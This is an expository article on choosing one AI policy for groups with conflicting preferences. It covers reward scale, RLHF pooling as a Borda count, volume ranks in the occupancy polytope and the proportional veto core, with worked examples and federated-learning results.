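# Veto cores, quantile fairness and proportional representation in choosing one AI policy for many groups

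## The problem of choosing one policy for several groups

Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing a single way for an AI system to behave when the people it serves want different things. It belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. The obvious methods add up everyone's scores or pool everyone's votes, and both can leave a large minority with no influence. Other methods, some adapted from voting theory of the 1980s, guarantee each group a share of influence.

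### Policies, rewards and voters

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A state is a situation the system can be in, and an action is something it can do there. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the output.

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study voters who face the same states and actions and differ only in their reward functions. A voter's reward function gives a number for how much that voter values each action in each state. A policy's return is the average reward it earns over time under one reward function. It equals the sum of the rewards for every pair of state and action, each weighted by the share of time the policy spends on that pair. Each voter prefers whichever policy has the higher return under their own reward function.

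A voter is one unit with a say in the choice of policy, usually a person. A group is a set of voters with the same preferences. A coalition is any set of voters, so it may combine two groups or include only part of one.

### A small example

Suppose there is one state and two actions, a and b, which might be two answers to a contested question. Of 100 voters, 60 want only a, so they give it a reward of 1 and give b a reward of 0. The other 40 want only b and give the opposite rewards. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of playing a. A voter who wants a gets a return of p, and a voter who wants b gets 1 − p.

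Adding the rewards gives, per head,

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.

The sum rises with p, so it is highest at p = 1, where the system always plays a and 40% of the voters get nothing. A majority of 51 to 49 would produce the same policy, because the sum is a straight line in p, which peaks at one end unless it is flat.

Now double the minority's rewards, so that b is worth 2 to each of them. The sum becomes

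0.6p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.2p,

and the best policy flips to p = 0. No voter has changed their mind about anything: all 100 rank every policy exactly as before. The flip comes when the multiplier passes 1.5, where all policies tie. Adding a constant to someone's rewards does no such harm, since it raises the total equally for every policy. The scale is what matters.

If b really matters twice as much to each minority voter as a does to each majority voter, a utilitarian should welcome the flip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result that, in a choice between two options, total utility is highest when each voter's weight is proportional to their stake in the decision. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify using the sum of users' utilities as the target for training language models. Counting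 intensity is therefore a smaller problem for the sum than having to know the intensities on a common scale.

### Why inferred rewards have no common scale

Voters rarely write down a reward function, so developers infer one from what people do. This inference needs a model of how behaviour follows from rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under most such models, several reward functions fit the same behaviour. In the example, a minority voter who chose the policy alone would play b every time. Rewards of 0 for a and 1 for b predict that behaviour, but so do rewards of 0 and 2, or 5 and 5.01.

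How much of a reward function remains undetermined depends on the data used to infer it, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works this out for each type of data. Error-free comparisons between courses of behaviour always leave the function's scale undetermined, and even a voter's complete preferences over gambles between courses of behaviour do not fix it. This is harmless for a single user, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change which policy is best, but it becomes harmful when a developer adds together functions inferred from different people.

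Noisy choices are a partial exception. In a common model of human error, the odds of choosing b over a grow exponentially with the gap in reward, so the size of the gap can be estimated from the error rate. At one standard noise level, a voter who picks b 73% of the time has a gap of 1, and one who picks it 88% of the time has a gap of 2. But a voter with twice the gap and twice the noise picks b just as often. Comparing two people's intensities this way therefore assumes that they are equally careful, and Skalse and colleagues warn that the information depends heavily on the precise form of the noise.

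Affine invariance is therefore appealing. An aggregation method has this property if its result does not change when a voter's rewards are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. Alamdari and colleagues strongly prefer such methods. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen showed that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when rewards have no common scale. No rule can then rank three or more options for every possible set of rewards while also following unanimous preferences, judging each pair only by the voters' rewards for that pair, and avoiding a dictator.

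A simple way to get affine invariance is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst policy returns 0 and their best returns 1, and then add the rewards up. A known objection is that a person content with cheap food and a person content only with caviar count as equally well off once each has their favourite. Rescaling also doesn't help the minority in the example, because the rewards there were already on that scale and the sum gave p = 1.

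### Pooling everyone's comparisons

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons instead of numerical ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two outputs is better. The developers fit one reward function to all the comparisons and train the model to score well on it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats the fitting step as a voting rule that penalizes a reward function for ranking a pair of outputs against a voter's stated preference.

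The standard fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a beats b is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is the reward of a minus the reward of b. In the example, a wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With any positive gap, the policy that maximises the fitted reward plays a every time, so p = 1 again and the minority still gets zero. Under pooling, doubling the minority's rewards no longer changes the result, provided voters simply pick the action they like better, because they would make the same choices.

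With more than two options, the fitted reward ranks outputs by their Borda score, which is how often each output beats a randomly drawn rival. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who championed the voting rule in 18th-century France. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the ideal case, in which the data are complete and the reward for each output can be set freely. At the best fit, each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the reward, ranking outputs by fitted reward is the same as ranking them by actual win rate. Ernst Zermelo found the equality between predicted and actual win rates in 1929, and Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the Borda result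 to RLHF.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly. Choosing the policy with the highest sum of true utilities would keep the information in. But the researchers caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do not conclude that stronger preferences should always prevail.

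Pooling can also favour the minority. Suppose the example had a third output, b′, a slightly clumsier wording of b that everyone likes a little less than b. The majority would then rank a, b, b′ and the minority b, b′, a. Output a would still win 60% of the time against a random rival, but b would win 70%, since it takes 40% of the votes against a and all of them against b′. The fitted reward would therefore be highest for b, and the policy that maximises it would never produce a, although 60% of voters rank a first and it beats both rivals head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda. The majority could restore a's lead by falsely claiming to prefer b′ to b, which would lower b's win rate to 40%.

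Two common steps in training change the numbers further. Some developers replace the conflicting labels on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting, as Halpern and colleagues note. In the two-action example, this removes the minority's labels from the data. Developers also penalise the trained policy for drifting from a starting policy, which keeps p below 1. The odds of a over b become the starting odds times 1.5 to the power t, where t measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. From an even start, t = 1 gives p = 0.6, which happens to match the population, but t = 5 gives 0.88 and t = 10 gives 0.98. A starting policy that plays a 90% of the time ends at 0.93 even with t = 1. The minority's preferred action therefore keeps some probability, but how much depends on training settings as well as on the minority's size.

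### The axioms

Social choice theorists compare rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule might have. Seven of them matter for what follows.

- A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives every voter at least as high a return and some voter a higher one.
- A rule is anonymous if swapping preferences between voters leaves the result unchanged.
- A rule is neutral if relabelling the options relabels the result in the same way and does nothing else.
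- A rule meets the majority criterion if an option that more than half the voters rank first always wins.
- A rule meets the Condorcet criterion if an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes always wins.
- A rule is clone independent if adding a copy or near-copy of one option does not materially change how the others fare.
- A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

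Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that reward fitting can violate even Pareto optimality, which seems a minimal requirement, when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the output. In such a violation, every voter prefers one output to another, but the fitted reward ranks the other higher. In the two-action example, raising p helps one group and hurts the other, so every policy from p = 0 to p = 1 is Pareto optimal and the axiom doesn't help choose among them.

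The majority criterion, by contrast, selects p = 1 in the example, because 60 per cent of voters rank it first. The Condorcet criterion selects it too, because p = 1 beats every other policy by 60 votes to 40. Any rule that leaves the minority with something here must therefore violate both criteria. Limiting the possible results to "always a", "always b" and a tie does not avoid the problem, because Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for two options that accepts every pattern of votes, is anonymous and neutral, and responds positively to a change of votes, including by breaking ties. The groups can share the outcome because the system can mix its actions, which turns two options into a continuum.

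A commitment to sharing influence leaves open what share each group deserves and what it is a share of, and the proposals that follow differ in their answers. A group's claim usually rests on headcount, though the utilitarian result about stakes would weigh voters differently. A claim to 40% could mean that the system plays b 40% of the time. It could also mean a right to rule out 40% of all possible policies, which requires a way to measure parts of an infinite set; Alamdari and colleagues use volume. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) instead measure a group's share by its agreement with the collective ranking, and find that averaging the voters' scoring weights can leave a minority with no agreement at all.

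## Ranking an infinite set of policies by volume

Many voting rules, including Borda's, depend on counting options. This doesn't work for policies, because a policy can give an action any probability from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many of them. Deterministic policies, which pick a single action in each state, are finite in number but far too many to list. The problem on which Alamdari and colleagues tested their methods has 243 states and six actions, and therefore about 10^189 deterministic policies. Alamdari and colleagues instead treat each policy as a point in a geometric shape and measure sets of policies by volume. A voter's top 40% of policies is then the set of that voter's most preferred policies that fills 40% of the shape's volume.

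### From policies to points

The environment is a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition rule P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and voter i's reward for that action in that state is R_i(s, a).

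Run a policy for a long time and record the share of steps on which the system is in state s and takes action a. That share is d(s, a), and the full list of shares is the policy's occupancy measure. It always meets three conditions:

- No share is negative: d(s, a) ≥ 0.
- The shares add up to one: Σ d(s, a) = 1, summing over all states and actions.
- The system enters each state as often as it leaves it: for every state s, Σ d(s, a) = Σ P(s′, a′, s) d(s′, a′), where the left side sums over the actions a and the right side over all states s′ and actions a′.

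All three conditions are linear, so the lists that satisfy them form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, such as a polygon or a cube, in any number of dimensions. We call it the occupancy polytope, O. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the third condition gains a term for the starting state, but the lists still form a polytope.

The third condition encodes the dynamics. Suppose a system is either idle or busy. When idle, it can wait or start a job that makes it busy for exactly one step, after which it is idle again. The condition then requires the share of time spent busy to equal the share spent starting jobs, so no policy can keep the system busy more than half the time. A policy that starts a job on a fraction q of its idle steps is busy for q/(1 + q) of the time. The polytope is a line segment from never busy to busy half the time.

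A policy's occupancy measure also determines the policy, by division:

π(a|s) = d(s, a) / (total share of time in state s).

If the system spends a third of all steps waiting while idle and a third starting jobs, it starts a job on half of its idle steps. In a state that the policy never visits, the formula would divide by zero, so Alamdari and colleagues give every action there the same probability. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every point of the polytope comes from some policy. Two policies can share a point if they differ only in states that neither reaches. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) points out that expected results depend on a policy only through its occupancy measure, so no voter has a reason to care about the difference between two such policies.

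Voter i's return from a policy weights each reward by its share of time, which makes it the dot product of the two lists:

J_i(π) = Σ d(s, a) R_i(s, a) = d · R_i.

Since a voter's return is linear in d, the policies that give them a particular return lie on a flat slice through the polytope, and slices for different returns are parallel. A voter's ranking of infinitely many policies therefore depends only on the direction in which their return rises fastest. The shape of O, which is the same for all voters, captures the complicated ways an action now affects later states.

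### Rank as a fraction of volume

For each voter i and each return v, let F_i(v) be the fraction of the polytope whose return to that voter is at most v:

F_i(v) = vol{x in O : x · R_i ≤ v} / vol(O).

Volume here means length for a segment, area for a flat figure, and so on. A policy's rank for voter i is F_i(J_i(π)), the function evaluated at the policy's own return. The rank runs from 0 for the voter's worst policy to 1 for their best, and it equals the probability that the voter likes π at least as much as a policy drawn uniformly at random from O.

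These ranks are affine invariant. If a voter's rewards change from R to kR + c, with k positive, every policy's return changes from J to kJ + c, because the shares of time add up to one. The same policies then have a return no higher than π's, so they fill the same volume and π's rank does not change.

In the example with 60 voters who want a and 40 who want b, the polytope is the segment of policies from p = 0 to p = 1. For a voter who wants a, the policies with a return of at most p are those from 0 to p, so F = p. For a voter who wants b, the rank is 1 − p. The policy p = 0.6 therefore has rank 0.6 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority. Doubling the minority's rewards raises their return from this policy from 0.4 to 0.8, but its rank remains 0.4 because their return from every other policy doubles too.

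On a segment like this one, rank and return coincide, which can mislead. Add a third action, c, and the polytope becomes a triangle with one corner for each action. A voter who wants only a gets a return v equal to the probability of a. The policies that give this voter more than v form a smaller triangle at the a corner, a copy of the whole with its sides shrunk by a factor of 1 − v. Its area is (1 − v)² of the total, so

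F(v) = 1 − (1 − v)².

If there are three actions and a voter values only action *a*, a policy that plays *a* with probability p has rank 1 − (1 − p)² for that voter. Playing *a* a third of the time gives rank 5/9, and playing it half the time gives 3/4. With m actions, the exponent becomes m − 1. Among ten actions, a policy that plays *a* half the time ranks above 99.8% of policies, because most policies spread their probability widely. A policy can therefore rank high compared with the alternatives even when its return is modest.

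Ranking by volume came from work on federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. In *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) define a model's rank for a participant as the fraction of all models that the participant likes no more than that model. They used ranks because it can be impossible to guarantee everyone even a small fraction of their best achievable utility. In one of their examples, two participants could each get a utility of 1 from some model, but every model gives at least one of them 0.

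Ranks avoid that impossibility because they measure the share of models that are no better for a participant, rather than the benefit itself. Suppose two participants each benefit from only a tenth of the models, and the two tenths do not overlap. A model that is useless to both then has rank 0.9 for both, since 90% of models are no better for either. Such large ties cannot arise in the occupancy polytope unless a voter is indifferent between all policies, because the policies that give any other voter the same return form a flat slice with no volume. Alamdari and colleagues set indifferent voters aside, and for everyone else a rank above 0 means a return above their minimum.

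### What ranks leave unsettled

Affine invariance removes only part of the uncertainty about inferred rewards. Alamdari and colleagues assume that a developer has recovered each voter's reward function accurately, apart from its scale and starting point, but a developer who only observes behaviour may learn much less. On the triangle, a voter who always plays a might have rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for the three actions, or 1, 0.9 and 0. Both sets predict the same choice, though neither is an affine version of the other. The policy that always plays b has rank 0 under the first set and rank 0.9 under the second, where only a tenth of the triangle gives a higher return. A developer therefore needs to know how voters compare the policies that are not their favourites, and could ask them for comparisons.

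Nor do ranks protect a minority by themselves. The volume version of Borda count, as Alamdari and colleagues define it, picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks over all voters. In the two-action example that sum is

60p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 20p,

which is highest at p = 1. Ranks have cured the sensitivity to scale, but the majority still takes everything. The proportional veto core and quantile fairness use the same ranks without adding them up.

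Some rank-based rules are much easier to compute than others. Requiring a voter's rank to be at least q means requiring their return to be at least some number, which is one linear condition on the occupancy measure. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find a policy that meets such a condition for every voter. Borda count is harder, because the sum of ranks can have several separate peaks, and Alamdari and colleagues leave its complexity open. They prove that finding the plurality winner, the policy that is optimal for the most voters, is hard even to approximate.

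### Computing the volumes

Finding that number for a given q means inverting F_i. A binary search does this by repeatedly guessing a return, measuring the volume of policies below it, and halving the range. Ten volume measurements, which take up most of the computation, locate the return to within a thousandth of the voter's full range.

Measuring volume exactly is infeasible in general. *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies* (2026) cites Leonid Khachiyan's 1989 result that computing a polytope's volume is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a difficult puzzle. Random sampling makes approximation feasible. *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) credits Dyer, Frieze and Kannan with the first randomised method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. The method uses a chain of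 nested shapes, each only moderately larger than the last. A random walk draws points from each shape, the fraction that land in the next smaller one estimates the ratio of their volumes, and multiplying the ratios gives the total. The chain is necessary because, in many dimensions, a small shape takes up so little of a large one around it that direct sampling would almost never hit it.

In d dimensions, the fastest known method takes about d³/ε² steps to estimate the volume of a shape that is not too elongated with a relative error of ε. The polytope in the test problem has 1,215 dimensions, five free probabilities in each of 243 states. At an error of 10%, that means around 180 billion steps, before constants and logarithmic factors. Even drawing a single point almost uniformly from a convex shape takes about d^3.5 checks of whether a point lies inside it, according to *Tight Bounds for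 Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026). These are worst-case guarantees, and random walks may do better in practice, but they explain why an experimenter would look for a shortcut.

Alamdari and colleagues instead sampled policies in their experiments. The test problem has five warehouses, each in a normal, risky or incident stage, and a system that can inspect at most one of them per step. The researchers drew 500,000 random policies, computed every voter's return from each, and fitted a generalised logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, to approximate each F_i. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about slices of convex shapes, gives some support to that choice of curve. It implies that the density of policies rises to a single peak as the return increases and then falls, so F_i steepens up to the peak and flattens after it. Sampling took under two hours per instance with 20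 processes in parallel. Each voting rule then ran in under ten minutes for ten voters.

If 500,000 policies are drawn uniformly over the polytope, a rank near the middle has a standard error of about 0.0007. The paper describes its draws only as random policies, though, and drawing action probabilities uniformly in each state gives a different result. In the idle-or-busy example, the policy with q = 1/2 is busier than half of all policies if q is drawn uniformly, but busier than two thirds of them by length along the polytope.

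The top of the curve is even less certain. In a problem with this many dimensions, a well-optimised policy probably scores higher than any randomly sampled policy, so its rank has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. Because the curve always rises, errors in it don't change how each voter orders the policies. But they can distort comparisons between two voters' ranks, which the rules depend on.

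### Larger and continuous problems

Alamdari and colleagues say that handling more than thousands of agents, states and actions will require further algorithmic advances. Their test was well below that size. Each extra warehouse triples the number of states, so a problem with ten warehouses would have 59,049 states. The researchers also leave open continuous states and actions, and environments whose transition rule the system has to learn as it goes.

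No work up to late 2026 appears to have extended volume ranks to large or continuous decision processes, though parts of a solution exist. *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) handles large state spaces by writing the occupancy measure as a weighted sum of a limited number of features and replacing the balance condition for each state with a smaller set of conditions. The linear program then has one variable per feature. Volume ranks computed this way would cover only the policies that the features can express, and the choice of features would influence every voter's ranking.

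Continuous spaces also make volume hard to define. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that occupancy measures exist for arbitrary states and actions. However, a space with infinitely many dimensions has no equivalent of ordinary volume, so sets of policies have to be measured in another way. Chaudhury and colleagues point out that the definition of rank works with any finite measure.

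For neural networks, Chaudhury and colleagues rank only a set of models they collect, instead of all possible models. To collect them, they start from one jointly trained model and move away from it by random distances in the direction that most improves each participant's utility. They describe one result as a model that every participant prefers to all but 5% of possible models, but in that experiment they ranked models only within the collected set plus three models from competing methods.

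*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) replaces volume with a probability distribution over texts, such as the outputs of a language model. The size of a set of texts is the chance that a random draw lands in it, so the method doesn't need to compute volumes. The number of draws it needs depends on the error allowed, not on the number of voters. However, it selects a single statement rather than a policy that has to act across many states.

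## The proportional veto core

A rule can let coalitions of voters veto options instead of adding up what voters gain from each one. In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a coalition's veto power should match its size, so that x% of the voters can veto about x% of the options. The options that survive every coalition's vetoes form the proportional veto core. Moulin worked with finite lists of options, and later researchers extended the idea to machine-learning models and policies.

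### Vetoes on a finite list

Moulin built on a procedure that Dennis Mueller published in 1978. The options are one proposal from each voter plus the status quo. Voters take turns striking off the option they like least among those left, and the one that remains is nobody's worst. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) point out in *Computing the proportional veto core* that the procedure needs exactly one more option than there are voters, and that the result can depend on who goes first. Moulin's definition has neither limitation, because it gives veto power to coalitions and works for a list of any length.

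Suppose there are n voters and m options. A coalition T blocks option c if all its members prefer every option in some set B to c, and B is large enough:

|B|/m > 1 − |T|/n.

Here |B| is the number of options in B and |T| is the number of voters in T. The larger the coalition, the fewer better options its members need to agree on. A coalition of 90% of the voters needs just over 10% of the options, and a coalition of 10% needs just over 90%.

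Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, put the same condition the other way round. Let L be the set containing c and every option that at least one member of T ranks below c. Then T blocks c if L is a smaller share of the options than T is of the voters:

|L|/m < |T|/n.

Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) explain in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* that no group should be able to use its vetoes to force a winner that all its members prefer to the chosen one. Because the inequality is strict, a coalition T can veto only the largest whole number of options below m|T|/n, which is slightly less than its share.

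Suppose 60% of voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The majority's share of the five options is exactly three, so it can veto two, and it blocks d and e. The minority's share is exactly two, so it can veto one, and it blocks a. Coalitions that mix the two groups block nothing, because the groups disagree about every pair of options. The core is therefore b and c. It excludes option a, although the majority ranks it first and it beats every other option by 60 to 40.

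On such a short list, a small change in the split can change the result. At 61 to 39 the majority can veto three options and only b is left, while at 59 to 41 the minority can veto two and only c is left.

Whether a rule should pass over the majority's favourite depends on what the vote is about. Ianovski and Kondratev discuss 100 people, of whom 60 rank three options in the order *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 in the order *b*, *c*, *a*. The core contains only *b*. If the options are meeting times, *b* is a sensible choice, since most people can probably attend, whereas *a* would leave the hall half empty. If they are presidential candidates, there is a good case for *a*, because 60% of the public would constantly challenge what *b* tried to do. The veto core suits decisions in which avoiding a bad outcome for a minority matters more than giving the majority its first choice. Rossi (2026) lists siting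 wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel among its applications in *Regularizing the Veto Core*.

### Why some option always survives

Moulin proved that coalitions can never block every option, so the core is never empty. A procedure called Serial Veto shows why. Every option starts with n points, and every voter has m vetoes, each of which removes one point. The voters cast their vetoes one at a time in some fixed order, always against the option they like least among those that still have points. There are nm points and nm vetoes, so the last veto removes the last point. Let c be the option that loses it.

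Option c had points until the end, so every veto by a member of a coalition T hit either c or an option that member ranks below c. All m|T| of the coalition's vetoes therefore fell on options in L. These options started with n|L| points in total, so m|T| ≤ n|L|. Dividing by nm gives |T|/n ≤ |L|/m, which means that T does not block c. This holds for every coalition, so c is in the core.

Suppose three majority voters and two minority voters apply Serial Veto to the five options, so that each option starts with five points. If the majority voters cast their 15 vetoes first, they remove e, d and c. The minority then removes a and finally b, so b is selected. If the minority voters go first, they remove a and b, and the majority then removes e, d and finally c, so c is selected. Both b and c are in the core. Aziz and colleagues note that, in general, the core consists of exactly the options that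 Serial Veto can select under some order.

Ianovski and Kondratev cite a further result of Moulin's about rules that base a coalition's veto power only on its size. If such a rule always leaves at least one option, it also leaves every option in the proportional veto core. It therefore cannot give coalitions enough power to veto options in the core without sometimes letting them veto every option.

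### Testing an option, and vetoing all at once

Applying the definition directly would mean checking every coalition, and 100 voters can form about 10^30 of them. Ianovski and Kondratev found a much faster test, which requires solving one maximum-flow problem for each option. This means finding how much can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacities, and standard algorithms do it in time that grows at most with the cube of the network's size.

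*Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) gives an equivalent test that is easier to picture. The voters share 100% of the veto power equally, and the options have equal capacities to absorb it, which also total 100%. In the test of option c, voters may use their power only on c and on options they rank below c. Option c is in the core exactly when all the voters can use all their power without exceeding any option's capacity. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching, this can fail only if some coalition has more power than its members' permitted options can absorb, and such a coalition blocks c.

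In the five-option example, each option absorbs 20% of the total power. When we test b, the minority may use only a and b, which together absorb exactly its 40%. The majority can put its 60% on c, d and e, so b passes. When we test a, the minority may use only a, which absorbs just half its power, so a fails. The same test works when voters or options have unequal weights.

Under Serial Veto, the order of voters can still decide the result. Kizilkaya and Kempe illustrate this flaw with two voters who have opposite preferences over two options. Whoever vetoes first gets their preferred option, though the only fair result is a tie. Kizilkaya and Kempe were looking for a rule with low distortion, which means that, using only rankings, it never picks an option whose total cost is far above the lowest possible. The rules they started from had the same flaw.

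Ianovski and Kondratev removed it with a procedure they call veto by consumption, in which all the voters act at once. Every option starts with one unit of capacity. Each voter eats their least-preferred remaining option at a rate of one unit per unit of time, then moves on to the next-worst when it is gone. The last option to run out wins, and if several run out last together, they tie. As before, the winner is in the core because the members of T eat only from L while c remains. Because no voter goes first, swapping two voters' rankings doesn't change the result.

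In the five-option example, the majority finishes e after a third of the time, d after two thirds and c at the end. The minority finishes a at the halfway point and b at the end, so b and c tie. Such ties become rare as the number of voters grows. Ianovski and Kondratev simulated a million elections for each combination of voters and options, with every ranking equally likely. With five options, elections with two voters had an average of 1.22 winners, and those with 100 voters had an average of 1.00.

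The core itself is often much larger. In their simulations, it contained on average 57% of the options when 100 voters chose among five. For a fixed number of options, the expected share approaches half as the number of voters grows. Adding a voter can also enlarge the core sharply. In one of their examples with five options, it grows from one option to four when a fifth voter joins. Random rankings may make the core look weaker than it is in practice, because they give large coalitions little to agree on, while real groups with shared interests can block more. Even so, the core mainly rules out bad options, and a developer often needs another rule to choose among the rest.

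### From lists to trained models

With infinitely many options, the fraction |B|/m no longer makes sense. The measure of B takes its place, which is the share of all options that B makes up, by volume or by some other yardstick. A coalition then blocks an option if all its members prefer a set of options with a measure of more than

1 − |T|/n + ε.

The slack ε makes blocking slightly harder. Chooi and colleagues, who apply the core to texts sampled from a language model, show why it is necessary with an infinite list of options numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Option 1 has half of the total measure, option 2 a quarter, option 3 an eighth, and so on, and every voter prefers higher numbers. Without slack, the voters together block every option, because each has a better one with positive measure. With any positive slack, options far enough along the list are not blocked, because all the options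 after them have a combined measure of less than ε. Chooi and colleagues prove that, whatever the preferences, the unblocked options have a total measure of at least ε.

Chaudhury and colleagues had already proved that the core with slack is never empty in federated learning, where the options are the models the participants could train together. Their proof assumes only that the set of models and the participants' utilities are measurable, a technical condition that practically any function meets. The result covers neural networks because the utilities don't have to be smooth or have a single peak.

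In the proof, the n participants again take turns. Each deletes their least favourite remaining models, up to a measure of 1/n − ε/(n + 1), which is slightly less than an equal share, so some models survive all n turns. Suppose that every member of a coalition T prefers every model in a set B to one of these survivors. No member deleted anything in B, because they would have deleted the survivor first. The measure of B is therefore at most 1 − |T|/n + ε|T|/(n + 1). This is below the threshold for blocking, so the surviving model is in the core.

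If the chosen model is in the core, each participant ranks it at 1/n − ε or higher, because a single participant counts as a coalition of one. The guarantee is stronger for participants with similar preferences. If a fraction α of all participants agree to within δ on the rank of every model, each of them ranks the chosen model at α − 2ε − 3δ or higher. If 90% of participants have identical preferences, this bound is nearly 0.9 for small ε.

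Chaudhury and colleagues argue that this stops a few unusual participants from lowering everyone else's utility. Suppose that the models lie along a line, that nine participants want one end of it, and that a tenth wants the other end and gets almost no utility from models elsewhere. Choosing the model that maximises the lowest utility gives all ten about 0.1 of their best possible utility. A model in the core gives the nine at least about 0.9. The tenth participant then gets only about 0.01, although their rank is still the guaranteed 0.1.

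Participants can't delete a fixed share of all possible neural networks in practice, so Chaudhury and colleagues' training method, Rank-Core-Fed, uses the finite collection described earlier. The collection is made by varying one model jointly trained with FedAvg, a standard method that averages the participants' updates. If the collection has m models, each of the n participants in turn deletes the m/n − 1 they like least. That leaves n models, and the server picks the one with the highest sum of utilities. The chosen model is in the core of the collection with a slack of n/m, which is 0.01 for ten participants and 1,000 models.

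The researchers tested the method on two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits with ten participants and one of small colour photographs with 100. They made the participants differ by rotating their images, using eight, four or two distinct angles. For comparison, they trained models with FedAvg alone, with CoreFed, whose fairness criterion uses utilities instead of ranks, and with q-FFL, which optimises an average of powers of the utilities. The table gives the lowest rank that any participant assigned to the final model.

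| Images | Distinct angles | FedAvg | CoreFed | q-FFL | Rank-Core-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Digits | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Digits | 2 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Photographs | 8 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Photographs | 4 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Photographs | 2 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Rank-Core-Fed came first in every row, by 0.02 to 0.04 over the best alternative. Its sum of utilities was within 1% of the best alternative's each time, so it achieved the extra fairness with little or no loss of total utility.

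These gains come from a setting with little conflict. The participants all wanted to recognise the same kinds of image and differed only in how their images were rotated. The theory guarantees a single participant a rank of only about 0.1 among ten participants and 0.01 among 100, but even FedAvg, which has no fairness goal, reached at least 0.79. The experiments don't show how the method performs when groups want opposite things.

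### Cutting the polytope

Alamdari and colleagues bring the core to policies by using volume in the occupancy polytope as the measure. Their algorithm has the voters cut the polytope in turn:

1. For voter 1, find a return v₁ such that the policies giving this voter no more than v₁ fill about 1/n of the polytope. The binary search described earlier does this.
2. Remove those policies. Because returns are linear, this takes a single flat cut, and what remains is still a polytope.
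3. Let each of the other voters in turn cut the same volume from what is left.
4. From the small region that remains after n cuts, pick the policy with the highest sum of returns.

The proof used for federated learning also shows that every policy in the final region is in the core. The cuts are affine invariant, but the sum of returns in the last step is not. Alamdari and colleagues first rescale each voter's returns to between 0 and 1. This rescaling is open to the objection about cheap food and caviar.

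The warehouse experiment did not include the veto core among the rules it compared, so it provides no evidence of how well the algorithm works at that size. The fitted curves used for other rules would not be enough for this algorithm, because they describe the whole polytope, while every voter after the first has to measure volumes in a polytope that others have already cut.

In the running example of 60 voters against 40, consider the policy that plays a with probability p. The majority prefers every policy above p, which is a fraction 1 − p of the segment. With zero slack, it blocks p if this fraction is more than 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it blocks every policy below 0.6. The minority prefers every policy below p, which is a fraction p of the segment, so it blocks p if p is more than 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Mixed coalitions block nothing, since the two groups never agree on an improvement. The core therefore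 contains only p = 0.6, the policy that plays a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time. With a small positive slack ε, the core is the range of policies within about ε of 0.6.

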